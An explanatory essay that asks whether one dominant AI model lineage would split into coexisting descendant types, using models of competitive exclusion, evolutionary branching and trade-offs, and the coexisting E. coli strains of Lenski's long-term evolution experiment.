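# How one ancestral AI model could split into coexisting descendant lineages

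## The question: what happens after one AI lineage has won

Writers on the future of AI often sort outcomes by how many actors hold decisive power. They call a world with one such actor a singleton and a world with several multipolar. A pole is an actor or coordinated group with its own resources and goals that others cannot simply overrule. Most of the discussion is about how a multipolar world becomes a singleton, rather than what happens afterwards. Suppose that one AI model, or one family of models, has displaced its rivals. Its owners and users would keep copying it and altering the copies. Would the altered copies settle into different kinds that last side by side, and would those kinds amount to several poles again?

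The worry that one AI lineage could win starts from how easily models can be copied. A trained model is a file of numbers, its weights, and once a developer has paid for the training, another copy costs only storage and the computing power to run it. Most organisations that need a capable model will find it cheaper to rent the best existing one than to train a rival. Human firms have never had this advantage. The essay *What fully automated firms will look like* discusses the writer Gwern Branwen's question of why today's businesses are not all descended from one superbly efficient corporation of fifty years ago. Branwen's answer is that corporations consist of people, who can't be copied. A firm staffed by AI models could copy its best engineer, its best team or its whole management, and spread whatever one copy learned to all the others. Easier internal coordination would also remove much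 of the reason to buy from other firms.

The essay stops short of predicting that a single firm will take over the economy, because a planner that grows too large loses the correction that profits and losses provide. Its author claims only 25% confidence in the general picture. Several companies still compete to build the most capable models. This section assumes that one lineage wins, which nobody has shown will happen.

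Biology suggests a hopeful answer, because a single founding population has repeatedly given rise to several species. Hardin (1960), in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, describes the ornithologist David Lack's work on the Galápagos finches, which descend from one ancestral population. Three species of ground finch live in the same habitat on the same islands. Lack came to think that some difference between them must keep them from competing seriously. An obvious candidate was the size of the seeds they eat, which he had earlier considered incidental.

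In the AI version of this argument, many parties hold copies of the winning model and adapt them to different work. An adaptation that makes a copy better at one kind of work makes it worse at another, so no single version is best at everything, and each version keeps some work in which the others cannot displace it. Versions that depend on different work and belong to different parties then acquire separate resources and goals. Biologists have observed the early steps of this sequence in living populations, such as finches, but those observations are not evidence for the last step, which extrapolates from ecology to politics.

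### How one model gives rise to others

The ancestor, or base model, is the single model from which all the others derive. A descendant, or derivative, is a model made by changing the ancestor or another descendant. A lineage is a line of descent that keeps its own changes over generations. Developers have four main ways of making descendants.

Fine-tuning trains a model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which changes its weights. A hospital group might fine-tune a general model on its discharge letters until the model drafts them in the house style. An adapter leaves the ancestor's weights unchanged and adds a small set of new ones for a single purpose. A translation agency could keep one copy of the base model on its server and load one adapter for patents and another for film subtitles.

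Distillation trains one model to reproduce another's behaviour without copying its weights. A phone maker might train a model small enough to run on a phone to reproduce a large model's answers to a million questions. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging each weight with its counterparts, and tends to work only if the models share an ancestor. A developer with one descendant tuned for mathematics and another tuned for Japanese could average their weights, hoping to get a model that solves mathematics problems in Japanese.

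*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps this sort of descent among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the leading public platform for sharing models. One family tree begins with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and contains 146 derivatives over five generations. Five of the base model's eighteen direct offspring are fine-tunes, and the other thirteen are quantizations, copies that store the same weights at lower numerical precision so they can run on cheaper machines. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, had offspring.

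### Reproduction, inheritance, variation and selection

Natural selection can act on things that are not alive. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) gives the usual conditions: members of a population vary, their variations persist from one generation to the next, and some variants spread better than others. Languages and legal systems meet these conditions, and so do AI models. Models reproduce by being copied. Descendants inherit traits through the weights or, in distillation, through the ancestor's recorded answers. Fine-tuning and merging supply the variation. Selection happens through many decisions about which model to download, rent, build on or switch off, and these decisions favor some models far more than others. *Darwin’s LLMs* notes that the most popular language models on Hugging Face have millions of downloads and the least popular have none.

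The parallel with bacteria is loose in ways that matter here. Bacterial mutations arise regardless of whether they are useful, whereas developers fine-tune models for a purpose. Laufer and colleagues found that, in the descriptive data accompanying each model, two fine-tunes of the same parent resemble each other, on average, more than either resembles the parent. This suggests that developers push descendants in the same directions. The descriptions change without diverging much, but they are a poor guide to how differently two models behave.

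Models also pass on what they have learned. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three mechanisms mathematically. In the Darwinian one, individuals keep the behaviour they inherit and the better lineages outgrow the rest. In the Lamarckian one, individuals learn and pass the improvement to their offspring, much as a fine-tuned model does when it becomes the base for another. In the third, which the paper calls agent-directed, individuals also generate variants of themselves and keep the best. When learning is effective enough, the Lamarckian population adapts faster than the Darwinian one, and the agent-directed population adapts faster still. But the paper's mathematical model has a single best behaviour for every individual, so it is a good guide to how quickly a population improves but not to whether one kind becomes two.

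In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria of success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Today's models mostly fit the breeder scenario, though critics dispute how far the Darwinian comparison holds. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, object that regulators cannot use the distinction until somebody turns it into measurable thresholds. The breeder's role both supports and weakens the hopeful argument, because a breeder can maintain types that would never survive in the wild, as dog breeders do, but can also end a type overnight for reasons unrelated to its merits.

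### When similar types can live side by side

Here, a type is a group of lineages that lives off the same resource or does the same tasks in the same way. The main obstacle to the coexistence of several types is competitive exclusion, which Hardin summarized as "Complete competitors cannot coexist." He illustrated it with a bank that has two depositors, one earning 2% compound interest and the other 2.01%. Whenever their combined funds reach two million dollars, the bank takes away one million, from each in proportion to their holdings. The cap represents the finite food or space of a real environment. The depositor with the higher rate ends up with all the money, however small the difference in interest.

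Exclusion may take a long time. If the two accounts start with equal balances and the bank pays interest once a year, the higher-interest account needs about 47,000 years to reach 99% of the total. The exclusion principle describes how a contest ends if nothing else changes, a condition that is hard to meet in a field that replaces its leading models every few months. We also can't always use it to predict the winner. Hardin cites experiments that Thomas Park ran for more than a decade, in which he kept two species of flour beetle together in closed containers. One species always died out, but under some fixed conditions it was not always the same one.

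The principle applies especially to close relatives. Darwin, whom Hardin quotes at length, argued that each new variety competes most with its closest relatives, because they need the same things. The descendants of one base model start with almost the same weights and the same abilities. Unless something separates them, they are complete competitors, and under Hardin's rule they cannot coexist.

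Niches can separate the winning lineage's descendants. A niche is a set of resources, tasks or users on which a type does better than its competitors. A hypothetical market shows how this works and how it fails. Customers offer 1,000 jobs a month, 600 in coding and 400 in legal drafting. Two fine-tuned descendants of one ancestor compete for them, a coding type and a legal type. A copy of the coding type is twice as likely as a copy of the legal type to win a coding job, and the reverse is true for legal jobs. Each month, the operators run one copy of a type for every job that type won the month before, so a type grows if its copies win more than one job each on average and shrinks if they win fewer.

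When a few legal copies enter a market full of coding copies, each wins an average of 1.1 jobs (0.6 × ½ = 0.3 coding jobs and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 legal jobs), so the legal type grows by 10% a month. Ecologists call this growth rate of a rare newcomer its invasion fitness. A few coding copies in a market full of legal ones win 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × ½ = 1.4 jobs each. Either type can grow when rare, so neither can drive the other out, and the market settles at 800 coding copies and 200 legal ones. Legal copies decline when there are more than 200 of them, because they crowd one another on the legal jobs, and recover when there are fewer, an advantage of rarity called negative frequency dependence.

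If the mix changes to 700 coding jobs and 300 legal ones, the legal type disappears. When legal copies are rare, they win 0.35 + 0.6 = 0.95 jobs each, slightly fewer than they need. The legal type is still better at legal work and still benefits from being rare, but not enough to survive. A legal copy wins 65% as many jobs as a coding copy when legal copies fill the market, 76% when the two types are equally common, and 95% when legal copies are scarce. A legal specialist can survive in this market only if more than a third of all jobs are legal.

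So neither a speciality nor an advantage of rarity is enough by itself. Broekman (2019) points out that negative frequency dependence, an advantage of rarity, does not establish coexistence, though many field studies in ecology have treated it as evidence that species coexist. The paper recommends experiments that introduce a species at low numbers and track whether it increases. The review *The Invasion Criterion* gives the standard for such experiments, which is that stable coexistence requires every species in the community to increase when rare. The equivalent observation for AI models would be a type that lost most of its users and then regained them without a subsidy.

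The example assumes that both specialists already exist. Whether selection would make a single type split into them also depends on the shape of the trade-off between the two kinds of work.

### Does it split, does it last, and are the parts independent?

An ancestral model has split only when groups of its descendants occupy different niches. Having many descendants is not enough. Granite has thirteen quantized descendants, but they do the same work as Granite on smaller machines.

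The split between the coding and legal types above is ecologically stable, because each type recovers from a loss of numbers as long as no new types appear. It is evolutionarily stable only if both types also persist as new variants keep arising. Suppose a developer adds a third model to the settled market, one that matches the coding type at coding and the legal type at legal drafting. Its first copies win about 1.33 jobs each, and it spreads until both specialists are gone, because they were protected only by a trade-off that the new model doesn't face. Biologists call such a replacement a selective sweep.

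Whether the types are independent centres of power is a separate question, and ecology has no measure for it. A company might run ten specialized models, each for a different area, such as contracts, chip design or customer complaints. The ancestor has split, and the split may last as long as the company finds it useful. But the ten models still form a single centre of power, because one board sets their goals, one budget pays for their computing power, and the same engineers can retrain or delete any of them. *What fully automated firms will look like* describes a hypothetical extreme version, in which a central AI executive repeatedly sends out specialized distilled copies of itself and reabsorbs what they have learned.

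Ten start-ups that each fine-tune the same open model for a different trade have different owners and interests, but they may all lose their customers to the next general model within a year. If ten governments each ran an unaltered copy of one model, on their own hardware and under their own command, the lineage would not have split. There might still be ten centres of power, unless the copies acted as one because their weights were identical. Writers about multipolarity disagree about that possibility.

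## The mathematics of one type splitting into two

Biologists use adaptive dynamics to work out whether a single type would split into two. This mathematical theory describes how traits change over many generations when each variant's success depends on which other variants are present. In evolutionary branching, selection leads a population to a particular trait value and then splits it there into two types whose traits diverge. Biologists developed the theory for organisms, so applying it to AI models is an extrapolation.

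### One mutant at a time

*Evolutionarily singular strategies and the adaptive growth and branching of the evolutionary tree* (Geritz, Kisdi and colleagues, 1998) begins with a population in which every individual has the same value x of one trait, such as body size. This is the resident type. Individuals reproduce asexually, and their offspring are identical to them except for an occasional mutant with a slightly different value y. Mutants are so rare that the population always reaches a stable size before the next one appears.

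One mutant among thousands of residents has almost no effect on the conditions it lives in. Its prospects depend on its growth rate while rare, called its invasion fitness and written s(y, x) for a mutant y among residents x. The mutant dies out if s(y, x) is negative and can spread if it is positive, although it may still die out by chance while rare. If mutants can grow when rare among residents, but residents cannot grow when rare among mutants, the mutants replace the residents and become the new resident type.

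The selection gradient is the slope of s(y, x) with respect to y, measured at y = x. When it is positive, mutants with slightly larger trait values take over, and when it is negative, those with slightly smaller values do. The population moves in this direction in small steps until it nears a singular point, a value x* where the gradient is zero.

What happens next depends on two separate conditions. Evolution leads to the singular point x* from nearby if the gradient is positive below x* and negative above it. Once the population is at x*, neighbouring mutants can invade if x* is a local minimum of invasion fitness, because any mutant with a slightly different trait then grows faster than the residents. They can't invade if x* is a local maximum.

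Geritz and colleagues emphasize that whether evolution leads to a point is independent of whether neighbours can invade a population already there. If evolution leads to the point and no neighbour can invade, change stops with a single type. At some other points, no neighbour could invade, but a population starting right beside the point moves away from it. Doebeli and Ispolatov (2010) call this a Garden of Eden configuration in *Continuously stable strategies as evolutionary branching points*. Branching requires both that evolution leads to the point and that neighbours can invade once the population is there.

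*Individual-Based models for adaptive diversification in high-dimensional phenotype spaces* (Ispolatov, Madhok and Doebeli, 2015) explains that natural selection can bring a population to a trait value with lower fitness than those around it because the fitness landscape changes as the population moves. The dip in fitness starts out to one side of the population, which evolves away from it, towards higher fitness. But competition is strongest where most individuals are, so the dip follows the population and eventually catches up. Mutants on both sides then do better than the residents.

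The two types that form, x₁ and x₂, can each grow when rare in a population of the other. Geritz and colleagues show that, close to the branching point, the invasion fitness of a further mutant y is proportional to (y − x₁)(y − x₂), which is positive outside the pair and negative between them. A successful mutant therefore lies outside the pair and eliminates the type now in the middle, so the two surviving types are further apart. At a singular point that neighbours can't invade, the sign reverses. Two types may coexist there for a time, but only intermediate mutants succeed, and the pair eventually shrinks back into one type.

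### The standard competition model

Dieckmann and Doebeli (1999), in *On the Origin of Species by Sympatric Speciation*, apply these tests to competition for food. Their illustration is a bird whose beak size x determines the size of the seeds it eats. Two bell curves describe its situation:

K(x) = K₀ exp(−x²/2σK²)

a(y − x) = exp(−(y − x)²/2σa²)

K(x) is the number of birds that the seeds could support if every bird had beak size x. It peaks at x = 0, the beak size that suits the most common seeds, and its width σK measures how varied the seeds are. The second curve, a, is the strength of competition between two birds. It equals 1 when their beaks are identical and falls as their beaks differ more, with σa setting how quickly it falls.

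A population of N residents grows at the rate r[1 − N/K(x)] per head, where r is the growth rate without any crowding, so it levels off at N = K(x). A rare mutant meets all K(x) residents, but each of them counts as only a(y − x) of a full competitor. The mutant's own limit is K(y). Its growth rate is therefore

s(y, x) = r[1 − a(y − x)K(x)/K(y)]

To find the selection gradient, we differentiate the mutant's growth rate with respect to y and then set y equal to x. The competition curve is flat at its peak, so it contributes nothing, and the gradient is rK′(x)/K(x), or −rx/σK². This is positive when x is below zero and negative when x is above zero, so evolution leads to x* = 0 whatever the width of the competition curve. With σK = 1 and σa = 0.5, a mutant at 0.9 grows at about 0.11r among residents at 1, while a mutant at 1.1 declines at about 0.09r.

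The remaining test is whether neighbours can invade a population at zero. Setting x = 0 gives

s(y, 0) = r[1 − exp(−(y²/2)(1/σa² − 1/σK²))]

The curvature of this function at y = 0 is r(1/σa² − 1/σK²). If σa is smaller than σK, the curvature is positive, so the population is at a local minimum and branches. If σa is larger, the population is at a local maximum and stays a single type.

Suppose σK = 1 and a mutant appears at y = 0.5 among residents at 0. The seeds it eats could support about 88% as many birds as the residents' seeds. If σa = 0.5, each resident competes with the mutant 61% as strongly as with another resident. Dividing 0.61 by 0.88 gives 0.69, so the mutant grows at about (1 − 0.69)r = 0.31r. If σa = 2, each resident competes with it 97% as strongly, the ratio is 1.10, and the mutant declines at about 0.10r. The mutant gives up the same amount of food in both cases, but it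 escapes enough competition to make up for the loss only when the competition curve is narrower.

Dieckmann and Doebeli also simulated the birth and death of each individual, with σK = 1, σa = 0.4 and room for 500 individuals at the best trait value. The simulated population evolved to a trait value of zero and then split in two. Dieckmann and Doebeli expected the theory to work best in recently colonized habitats, where few other species compete for the food. A lineage that has just displaced its rivals would be in a similar position.

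For AI models, the trait could be the balance between speed and thoroughness, ranging from quick, cheap answers to slow, careful work. K(x) is then the number of running copies that customers would pay for if every model on offer struck the balance x, and σK is the variety in what they want. The competition width σa is how different two models must be before customers stop treating them as substitutes. With σa = 0.5, a shop that needs instant replies would not switch to a slower model. A developer who moves half a unit away from the crowded middle loses 12% of the potential business but faces 39% less competition from each rival copy there. With σa = 2, almost any model would suit almost any customer, so moving away from the middle loses business and barely reduces competition. A versatile model that can answer briefly or at length on request probably brings the market closer to the second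 case.

Even when σa is the smaller width, the population may not split into two distinct types. In *Complexity and Diversity*, Doebeli and Ispolatov (2010) model the distribution of traits as a smooth density rather than counting individuals. With bell curves, the population stays varied but forms one broad hump with no gap. With flatter-topped curves, it forms two separate peaks. Descendants of an AI model could similarly spread over a range of specialities without forming groups that depend on different work.

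### One generalist or two specialists

In many models of specialization, the deciding factor is the shape of the trade-off, which determines how much an all-rounder has to give up.

A simple model has two habitats of equal size, each with room for a fixed number of adults. A specialist's young always survive in its own habitat and never in the other. A generalist's young survive with probability g in both. When a few specialists enter a population of generalists, their young survive at 1/g times the residents' rate in one habitat and not at all in the other, so their numbers multiply by 1/(2g) each generation. When a few generalists enter an even mixture of the two specialists, their numbers multiply by 2g.

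With g = 0.7, rare specialists shrink to 0.71 times their number while rare generalists grow to 1.4 times theirs, so generalists take over. With g = 0.3, the factors are 1.67 for rare specialists and 0.6 for rare generalists, so the two specialists take over. On a graph of survival in one habitat against survival in the other, the trade-off curve bulges outward in the first case (mathematicians call it concave) and sags inward in the second (convex). A straight line, with g = 0.5, is the borderline, where neither type has an advantage. Kisdi (2001) also finds, in a genetic model of two habitats, that the linear trade-off is a borderline case and that whether evolution has a stable endpoint depends on which way the curve bends.

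Geritz and colleagues analyze a gradual version with three habitats of equal size. The habitats' best trait values are −d, 0 and d, and survival in each habitat falls off around its best value as a bell curve of width σ. Evolution always leads first to a generalist at 0. If d/σ is below 1.22, the generalist stays. Between 1.22 and 2.10, it splits into two types, each with one outer habitat to itself and a share of the middle one. Above 2.10, one of those two types splits again, leaving a specialist for each habitat.

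For two habitats with best values at −d and d, the general formula puts the threshold at d = σ, where the middle of the trade-off curve changes from curving outward to curving inward. So a small change in how much two kinds of work differ could decide whether they support one type or two.

Whatever the trade-off, competitive exclusion still applies if everyone competes for the same single thing. More generally, Geritz and colleagues point out that the number of coexisting types can't exceed the number of independent quantities through which individuals affect one another. If all customers in a market chose by the same overall score, there would be only one such quantity, and a lineage could have thousands of descendants without branching.

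The shape of the trade-off curve doesn't fully determine the outcome either. Ehrlich (2017) finds that convex and concave trade-offs often lead to the same pattern of coexistence, depending on how the traits translate into growth, and suggests sorting trade-offs by whether an intermediate type can invade the extreme ones. *Stochastic trade-offs and the emergence of diversification in E. coli evolution experiments* (2023) objects that earlier theorists chose their trade-off functions arbitrarily to get branching. Their equations then gave branching in every run or in none, whereas real *E. coli* populations split in many experiments but not all, and at widely different times. Because the choice of curve largely determines the result, applying this argument to AI models requires measured trade-offs.

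### More than one trait

AI models differ in many respects. In *Complexity and Diversity*, Doebeli and Ispolatov extend the bell-curve model to many traits and find that having more traits can make branching much easier, but only if the traits interact. If each trait affects competition independently, at least one must meet the single-trait condition for branching by itself, and the others don't help. Two traits interact when their combined effect differs from the product of their separate effects. For example, birds with both a large beak and large wings might be more aggressive than either trait alone would suggest.

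A population can diversify along a combination of two traits even if it would not diversify along either trait alone. The coefficient in each bell curve's exponent describes its steepness, and a narrower curve has a larger coefficient. If all the coefficients are 1, for both competition and food supply, the population is exactly at the threshold for diversification. Adding an interaction of 0.3 to the competition curve changes its coefficient to 1.3 along the diagonal where the two traits rise together, and to 0.7 along the diagonal where one rises as the other falls. The food coefficients are still 1, so competition fades faster than the food supply along the first diagonal, and the population diversifies in that direction.

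Interactions can also make a population diversify when it falls short of the threshold. If the competition coefficient is 0.1 too small in both traits, and the interactions in both curves take random values between −0.2 and 0.2, the population diversifies in about 56% of cases. The chance rises with more traits. In one set of calculations by Doebeli and Ispolatov, it approached certainty as the number of traits grew, even though the competition coefficient was only a fifth of the food coefficient in every trait. *Diversity and coevolutionary dynamics in high-dimensional phenotype spaces* (2017) adds that diversity eventually levels off, and does so at a higher value when there are more dimensions.

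This favours the idea that an AI lineage would split, since price, speed, writing style and skill with software tools plausibly interact in customers' choices. However, Ispolatov and colleagues note that when there are many traits, evolution may never settle at a singular point. The traits can keep changing in cycles or chaotically, so the population may never reach a branching point where it could split.

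They find that while selection pushes the whole population in one direction, a strong enough dip in fitness at right angles to that direction can split it sideways. A lineage of AI models might similarly become more generally capable each year while splitting over an unrelated trait, such as how much initiative a model takes. Such a split is less secure than one at a fixed point, because the direction of selection keeps turning and the conditions for splitting may hold only temporarily.

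### When developers make the changes

Random mutations in bacteria are mostly small, whereas a developer can retrain a model on a billion words of new text and produce one very different from the original. Geritz and colleagues found in simulations that their predictions remained fairly accurate with larger mutations. In the bell-curve model, s(y, 0) has the same sign for a mutant at any distance from the centre, so whether a mutant can invade a population there doesn't depend on the size of the mutation.

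But developers who deliberately take large steps can produce a pair of specialists in a market where evolution by small steps would not. Suppose that σK = 1 and σa = 2, which rules out branching, and that developers release two models at −1 and 1. Each can grow when rare, so they coexist. Whether they survive the release of a third model at 0 depends on the widths. With these values, the third model grows at about 0.33r and replaces them both. If σa is 0.5 instead, the third model also spreads, but all three survive.

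Developers can also build a model that avoids the trade-off, like the third model that took over the coding and legal market. *A general condition for adaptive genetic polymorphism in temporally and spatially heterogeneous environments* (Svardal, Rueffler and Hermisson, 2014) treats evolutionary stability as a guarantee against such a takeover, but the guarantee covers only variants subject to the trade-offs in the equations. In the bell-curve model with σa = 0.5, a new central model eliminates the specialists at −1 and 1 if the market would support about 4.5 times as many copies of it as of the old central model. With σa = 0.8, which still satisfies the branching condition, 1.3 times is enough. Large improvements therefore invalidate the prediction that the types will last, but not the condition for a split.

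Branching needs variants on both sides of the resident. Random mutation supplies them, but deliberate changes may all go in one direction. If developers all fine-tune toward the same customers, as the similarity between sibling models on Hugging Face suggests they might, nobody may try the other side for a long time, even though a model there would have prospered.

New models don't always start out rare, since a company can switch millions of users to a new version in a day. This could matter when the two curves have flatter tops than a bell curve. Doebeli and Ispolatov show in *Continuously stable strategies as evolutionary branching points* that a population may then split even at a point that no rare mutant can invade, provided that variants on both sides first reach a certain number. In their main example, with a competition curve 1.2 times as wide as the supply curve, each side needs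 about 9% of the central type's capacity. In a simulated population with room for 270 individuals, that threshold is about 24 on each side, and chance fluctuations were enough to start the split. A company with a large marketing budget could reach the threshold without relying on chance. Growth from rarity is still the right test of whether a type would recover after nearly disappearing, but a type that fails this test may still establish itself if it starts out with a large share of users.

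The theory also assumes that ecology is fast and evolution slow, so that each contest is over before the next mutant arrives. *Stochastic individual-based models* (Bovier and Kraut, 2026) quotes Hans Metz, a leading figure in adaptive dynamics, as admitting that this "holds good only rather rarely", but Metz thinks the conclusions are often still fair approximations. In simulations by Geritz and colleagues, new mutants often appeared before the losers of earlier contests had gone, and the outcomes were much the same, which supports his view to some extent.

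AI developers may release new models before customers have finished choosing among the old ones. The direction of selection would still be informative in such a market, but the set of models in use at one moment would not show whether all of them were stable types. Some could be in the process of being displaced, like the slower-growing of Hardin's two bank accounts.

Customers' needs can also change. Svardal and colleagues allow conditions to vary between places and over time. Lasting differences between places favour branching, especially when few individuals move between them. Variation over time alone favours branching only if enough individuals live through the bad periods, as older models kept in service might. Their analysis excludes prolonged change in one direction, such as global warming, so it would not cover a steady rise in what customers expect from every model.

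Finally, the basic theory assumes that offspring inherit from one parent. Copying a model's weights fits this assumption better than most animal reproduction does, but merging models does not fit it. Dieckmann and Doebeli repeated their simulation with sexual reproduction and found that branching never occurs if individuals mate at random, whatever the values of σa and σK. Parents from opposite ends of the trait range keep producing intermediate offspring, which fill the gap as fast as selection opens it. Branching returned when mating preferences could evolve. In one run, individuals came to prefer partners with a similar ecological trait, and the population had divided after about 200 generations. When the preference depended on an unrelated marker, such as colour, division took about 1,150 generations.

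Any two models in a lineage that has displaced its rivals could potentially be merged. But developers choose what to merge, and a firm that sells a specialist has little reason to average it with a model specialized for the opposite kind of work. If most merging is between models that do similar work, the branching condition should need only a modest correction, since Dieckmann and Doebeli found that when mates were ecologically similar, the requirements for branching were only slightly stricter than in asexual populations. If developers routinely merge models from across the range, two types may never form, even with σa well below σK.

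## Lenski's bacteria: two strains from one ancestor

Bacteria fit the theory of branching better than birds do, because each bacterium has a single parent and a new generation takes hours at most. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski began the long-term evolution experiment (LTEE) by starting twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from one ancestral strain. Researchers have kept them growing in separate flasks since then. The populations had recently reached 75,000 generations when Lenski wrote *Revisiting the Design of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Escherichia coli*, and a later notice on the project's website, *Return of the coli*, reports 82,000.

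Every day, a researcher moves 1% of each population into a flask of fresh liquid containing a little glucose. The bacteria use up the glucose within hours and then stop growing until the next transfer. Growing back to full size takes about 6.6 doublings a day, or about 2,400 generations a year. The researchers also freeze samples every 500 generations so they can go back and examine any stage of the experiment.

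Competitive exclusion predicts that each of these flasks should hold one winning strain at a time, plus others that are dying out. The flasks are well mixed, so a slower-growing strain has nowhere to shelter. The liquid contains both glucose and citrate, but the ancestor could use only the glucose as food.

### Two sizes of colony

In the population called Ara-2, however, two strains still live side by side. Researchers discovered this by accident when bacteria from the flask grew into colonies of two different sizes on agar plates (Huang, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024, *Evolution and stability of complex microbial communities driven by trade-offs*). They called the strains L, for large, and S, for small. *Quantifying the local adaptive landscape of a nascent bacterial community* (Ascensao, Wetmore and colleagues, 2023) dates the split to about generation 6,000, roughly two and a half years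 into the experiment.

Daniel Rozen and Lenski compared the two strains in 2000, and *Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs* (Mukherjee, Ealy and colleagues, 2023) summarizes their measurements. L grew about 20% faster than S in fresh medium, which should have eliminated S within weeks. But S did better than L once the glucose had run out. Using medium in which L had already grown, Rozen and Lenski found that S owed this advantage to nutrients L had left behind.

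The main nutrient appears to be acetate, which makes vinegar acidic. Großkopf, Consuegra and colleagues (2016), in *Metabolic modelling in a dynamic evolutionary framework predicts adaptive diversification of bacteria*, detected acetate in medium where L had grown for a day, but none after S had grown in the same medium. They also grew each strain alone with ten times the usual glucose, which made the quantities easier to measure. L finished its glucose within five hours but had barely begun to consume the acetate by the ninth hour. S took six hours to finish the glucose and had finished the acetate too by the ninth hour.

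### Why the faster strain leaves food behind

Biologists call it cross-feeding when one type lives partly on what another releases. This explains how S survives on any given day, but Huang and colleagues point out that cross-feeding shouldn't last. Acetate still contains usable energy, so a mutant that consumed its glucose completely and released nothing ought to do better than L. Even if L has to release acetate, it could eat it later in the day. If L did so as well as S, it would gain ground while the glucose lasted and lose none afterwards, and S would disappear.

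Researchers had already proposed other reasons why bacterial strains might coexist. One was that waste products build up until they poison the strain that makes them. Mukherjee and colleagues reject this for the LTEE because the flasks contain too little food for the waste to reach a toxic concentration. Another was that each strain specializes in a different concentration of glucose, but they know of no evidence that L and S differ in this way. They propose instead that two trade-offs, both rooted in the cell's chemistry, block both ways cross-feeding could collapse.

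The first trade-off is between growing fast and using glucose completely. A cell can extract energy from glucose by respiration, which breaks the sugar down fully, or by fermentation, which stops early and releases acetate. Fermentation wastes food but needs less protein for each unit of energy it delivers per hour. The cell can put the protein it saves into ribosomes, the structures that build more protein, and so it grows faster. Mukherjee and colleagues write the limit as

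j ≥ α(λ − λ₀)θ(λ − λ₀)

Here λ is the growth rate on glucose and j is the rate at which the strain releases acetate. The function θ is 0 when λ is below the threshold λ₀ and 1 when it is above. Strains that grow slower than λ₀ can therefore avoid releasing acetate. Above λ₀, the minimum release rate rises in proportion to λ − λ₀, and α sets how steeply it rises.

The second trade-off is between growing fast on glucose and switching quickly to acetate. To live on acetate, a cell has to build sugars from it, which means running the reactions that break down glucose in the opposite direction. Some of those reactions are practically irreversible, so the cell needs other enzymes to get round them, and running both directions at once wastes energy. After the glucose runs out, the bacteria stop growing for a while before they can start on the acetate. This delay, or lag, is longer for strains that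 were growing faster:

T ≥ β/(λC − λ)

T is the lag, β is a constant, and λC is a critical growth rate at which the lag becomes infinite and the strain can no longer switch. Both formulas are inequalities because they give the least acetate a strain can release and the shortest time it can take to switch. A badly adapted strain can exceed either minimum.

With made-up values of λ₀ = 0.7 and λC = 1, a strain that grows at a rate of 0.8 releases acetate at a rate of at least 0.1α and has a lag of at least 5β before it starts eating the acetate. If the strain grows at 0.9 instead, both minimums double, to 0.2α and 10β.

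The constants come from earlier measurements on NCM3722, a different laboratory strain of *E. coli*, so the formulas are a prediction about L and S rather than a description of them.

### One day with L common, and one with L rare

L grows 20% faster than S, so it doubles about 6.6 times while S doubles 5.5 times. By the time the glucose runs out, each L cell has left roughly twice as many descendants as each S cell. Suppose that the glucose in a flask supports 10,000 cells, and that every ten L cells release enough acetate to make one more S cell. For simplicity, suppose also that S releases no acetate and eats all of L's acetate before L's longer lag ends.

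On a morning when L is common, the fresh flask might hold 95 L cells and 5 S cells. When the glucose is gone, there are 9,744 L cells and 256 S cells, so the share of S has fallen from 5% to below 3%. But the large number of L cells has left enough acetate for 974 more cells. S uses all of it and ends the day with 1,230 cells, or 11% of the population, more than double its share that morning.

On a morning when L is rare, the flask starts with 5 L cells and 95 S cells. They grow on the glucose to 952 L cells and 9,048 S cells. The few L cells leave only enough acetate for 95 more S cells, adding about 1% to the S population. L makes up 9% of the cells at the end of the day, up from 5%.

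So each strain gains when it is rare, and the coexistence is stable. L gains about the same amount from glucose every day, while S gains from acetate, and the amount available to each S cell depends on the number of L cells. In this example, the number of S cells per L cell halves every day while the glucose lasts, then rises by 0.1. It settles at one S cell for every five L cells, or about 17% S. Ascensao and colleagues kept strains from generation 6,500 near their natural balance in three experiments, and S averaged between 15% and 21% of the population. This close match doesn't support the explanation, because the acetate yield in the example is invented.

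### Putting the explanation to the test

Mukherjee and colleagues first checked whether L and S differ as the two formulas require. L grew faster on glucose, released acetate faster, and had a longer lag before growing on acetate. The result for acetate release is fairly secure, with four cultures of each strain, but the difference in growth rate only just reached statistical significance, and the lag measurement rests on two small samples per strain. The researchers also needed much richer conditions than the LTEE provides, such as about 320 times the usual glucose concentration when measuring acetate release.

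They then gave L a gene for a cyan fluorescent protein and S a gene for a yellow one, mixed the strains, and diluted the cultures daily as in the LTEE. The cultures started with L and S in ratios of 10:1, 1:1 or 1:10, and within several days the strains coexisted stably in all of them. If one strain had instead been displacing the other very slowly, the cultures would have kept different proportions or all shifted toward the same strain.

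The researchers then set out to break the coexistence. They took cultures that had stabilized and continued the daily dilutions in two altered media. The first contained the usual glucose plus acetate with about twelve times as much carbon as the glucose. L soon disappeared, as their computer simulation had predicted. S no longer depended on L for acetate, and most of each day's growth was now on acetate, which L was slow to use.

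In the second medium they replaced glucose with glycerol, which *E. coli* consumes without releasing acetate. L again disappeared, while both strains survived in the cultures that stayed on glucose. Since acetate had protected S, one would expect S to disappear without it. L disappeared instead because it grows more slowly than S on glycerol. The switch therefore removed the acetate and also reversed which strain grew faster, so the experiment confirms the simulated conditions for coexistence but doesn't isolate the effect of the acetate.

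Daily laboratory dilutions can show only that the coexistence is ecologically stable. Mukherjee and colleagues simulated evolution to find out whether it would also survive the arrival of new variants. They began with three strains, each with its own growth rate and with exactly the acetate release and lag that the two limits allow. One strain always died out. The program then replaced it with a new strain, whose growth rate it picked at random between zero and λC, and ran the competition again.

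The researchers ran this simulation 10,000 times from random starting points, for 50,000 simulated days (about 137 years) each. Every run converged on the same two growth rates. One strain ended up close to the critical rate λC, growing as fast as it could, which left it almost unable to use acetate. The other grew only a little faster than the threshold λ₀. Once such a pair was in place, only near-copies of one or the other could invade.

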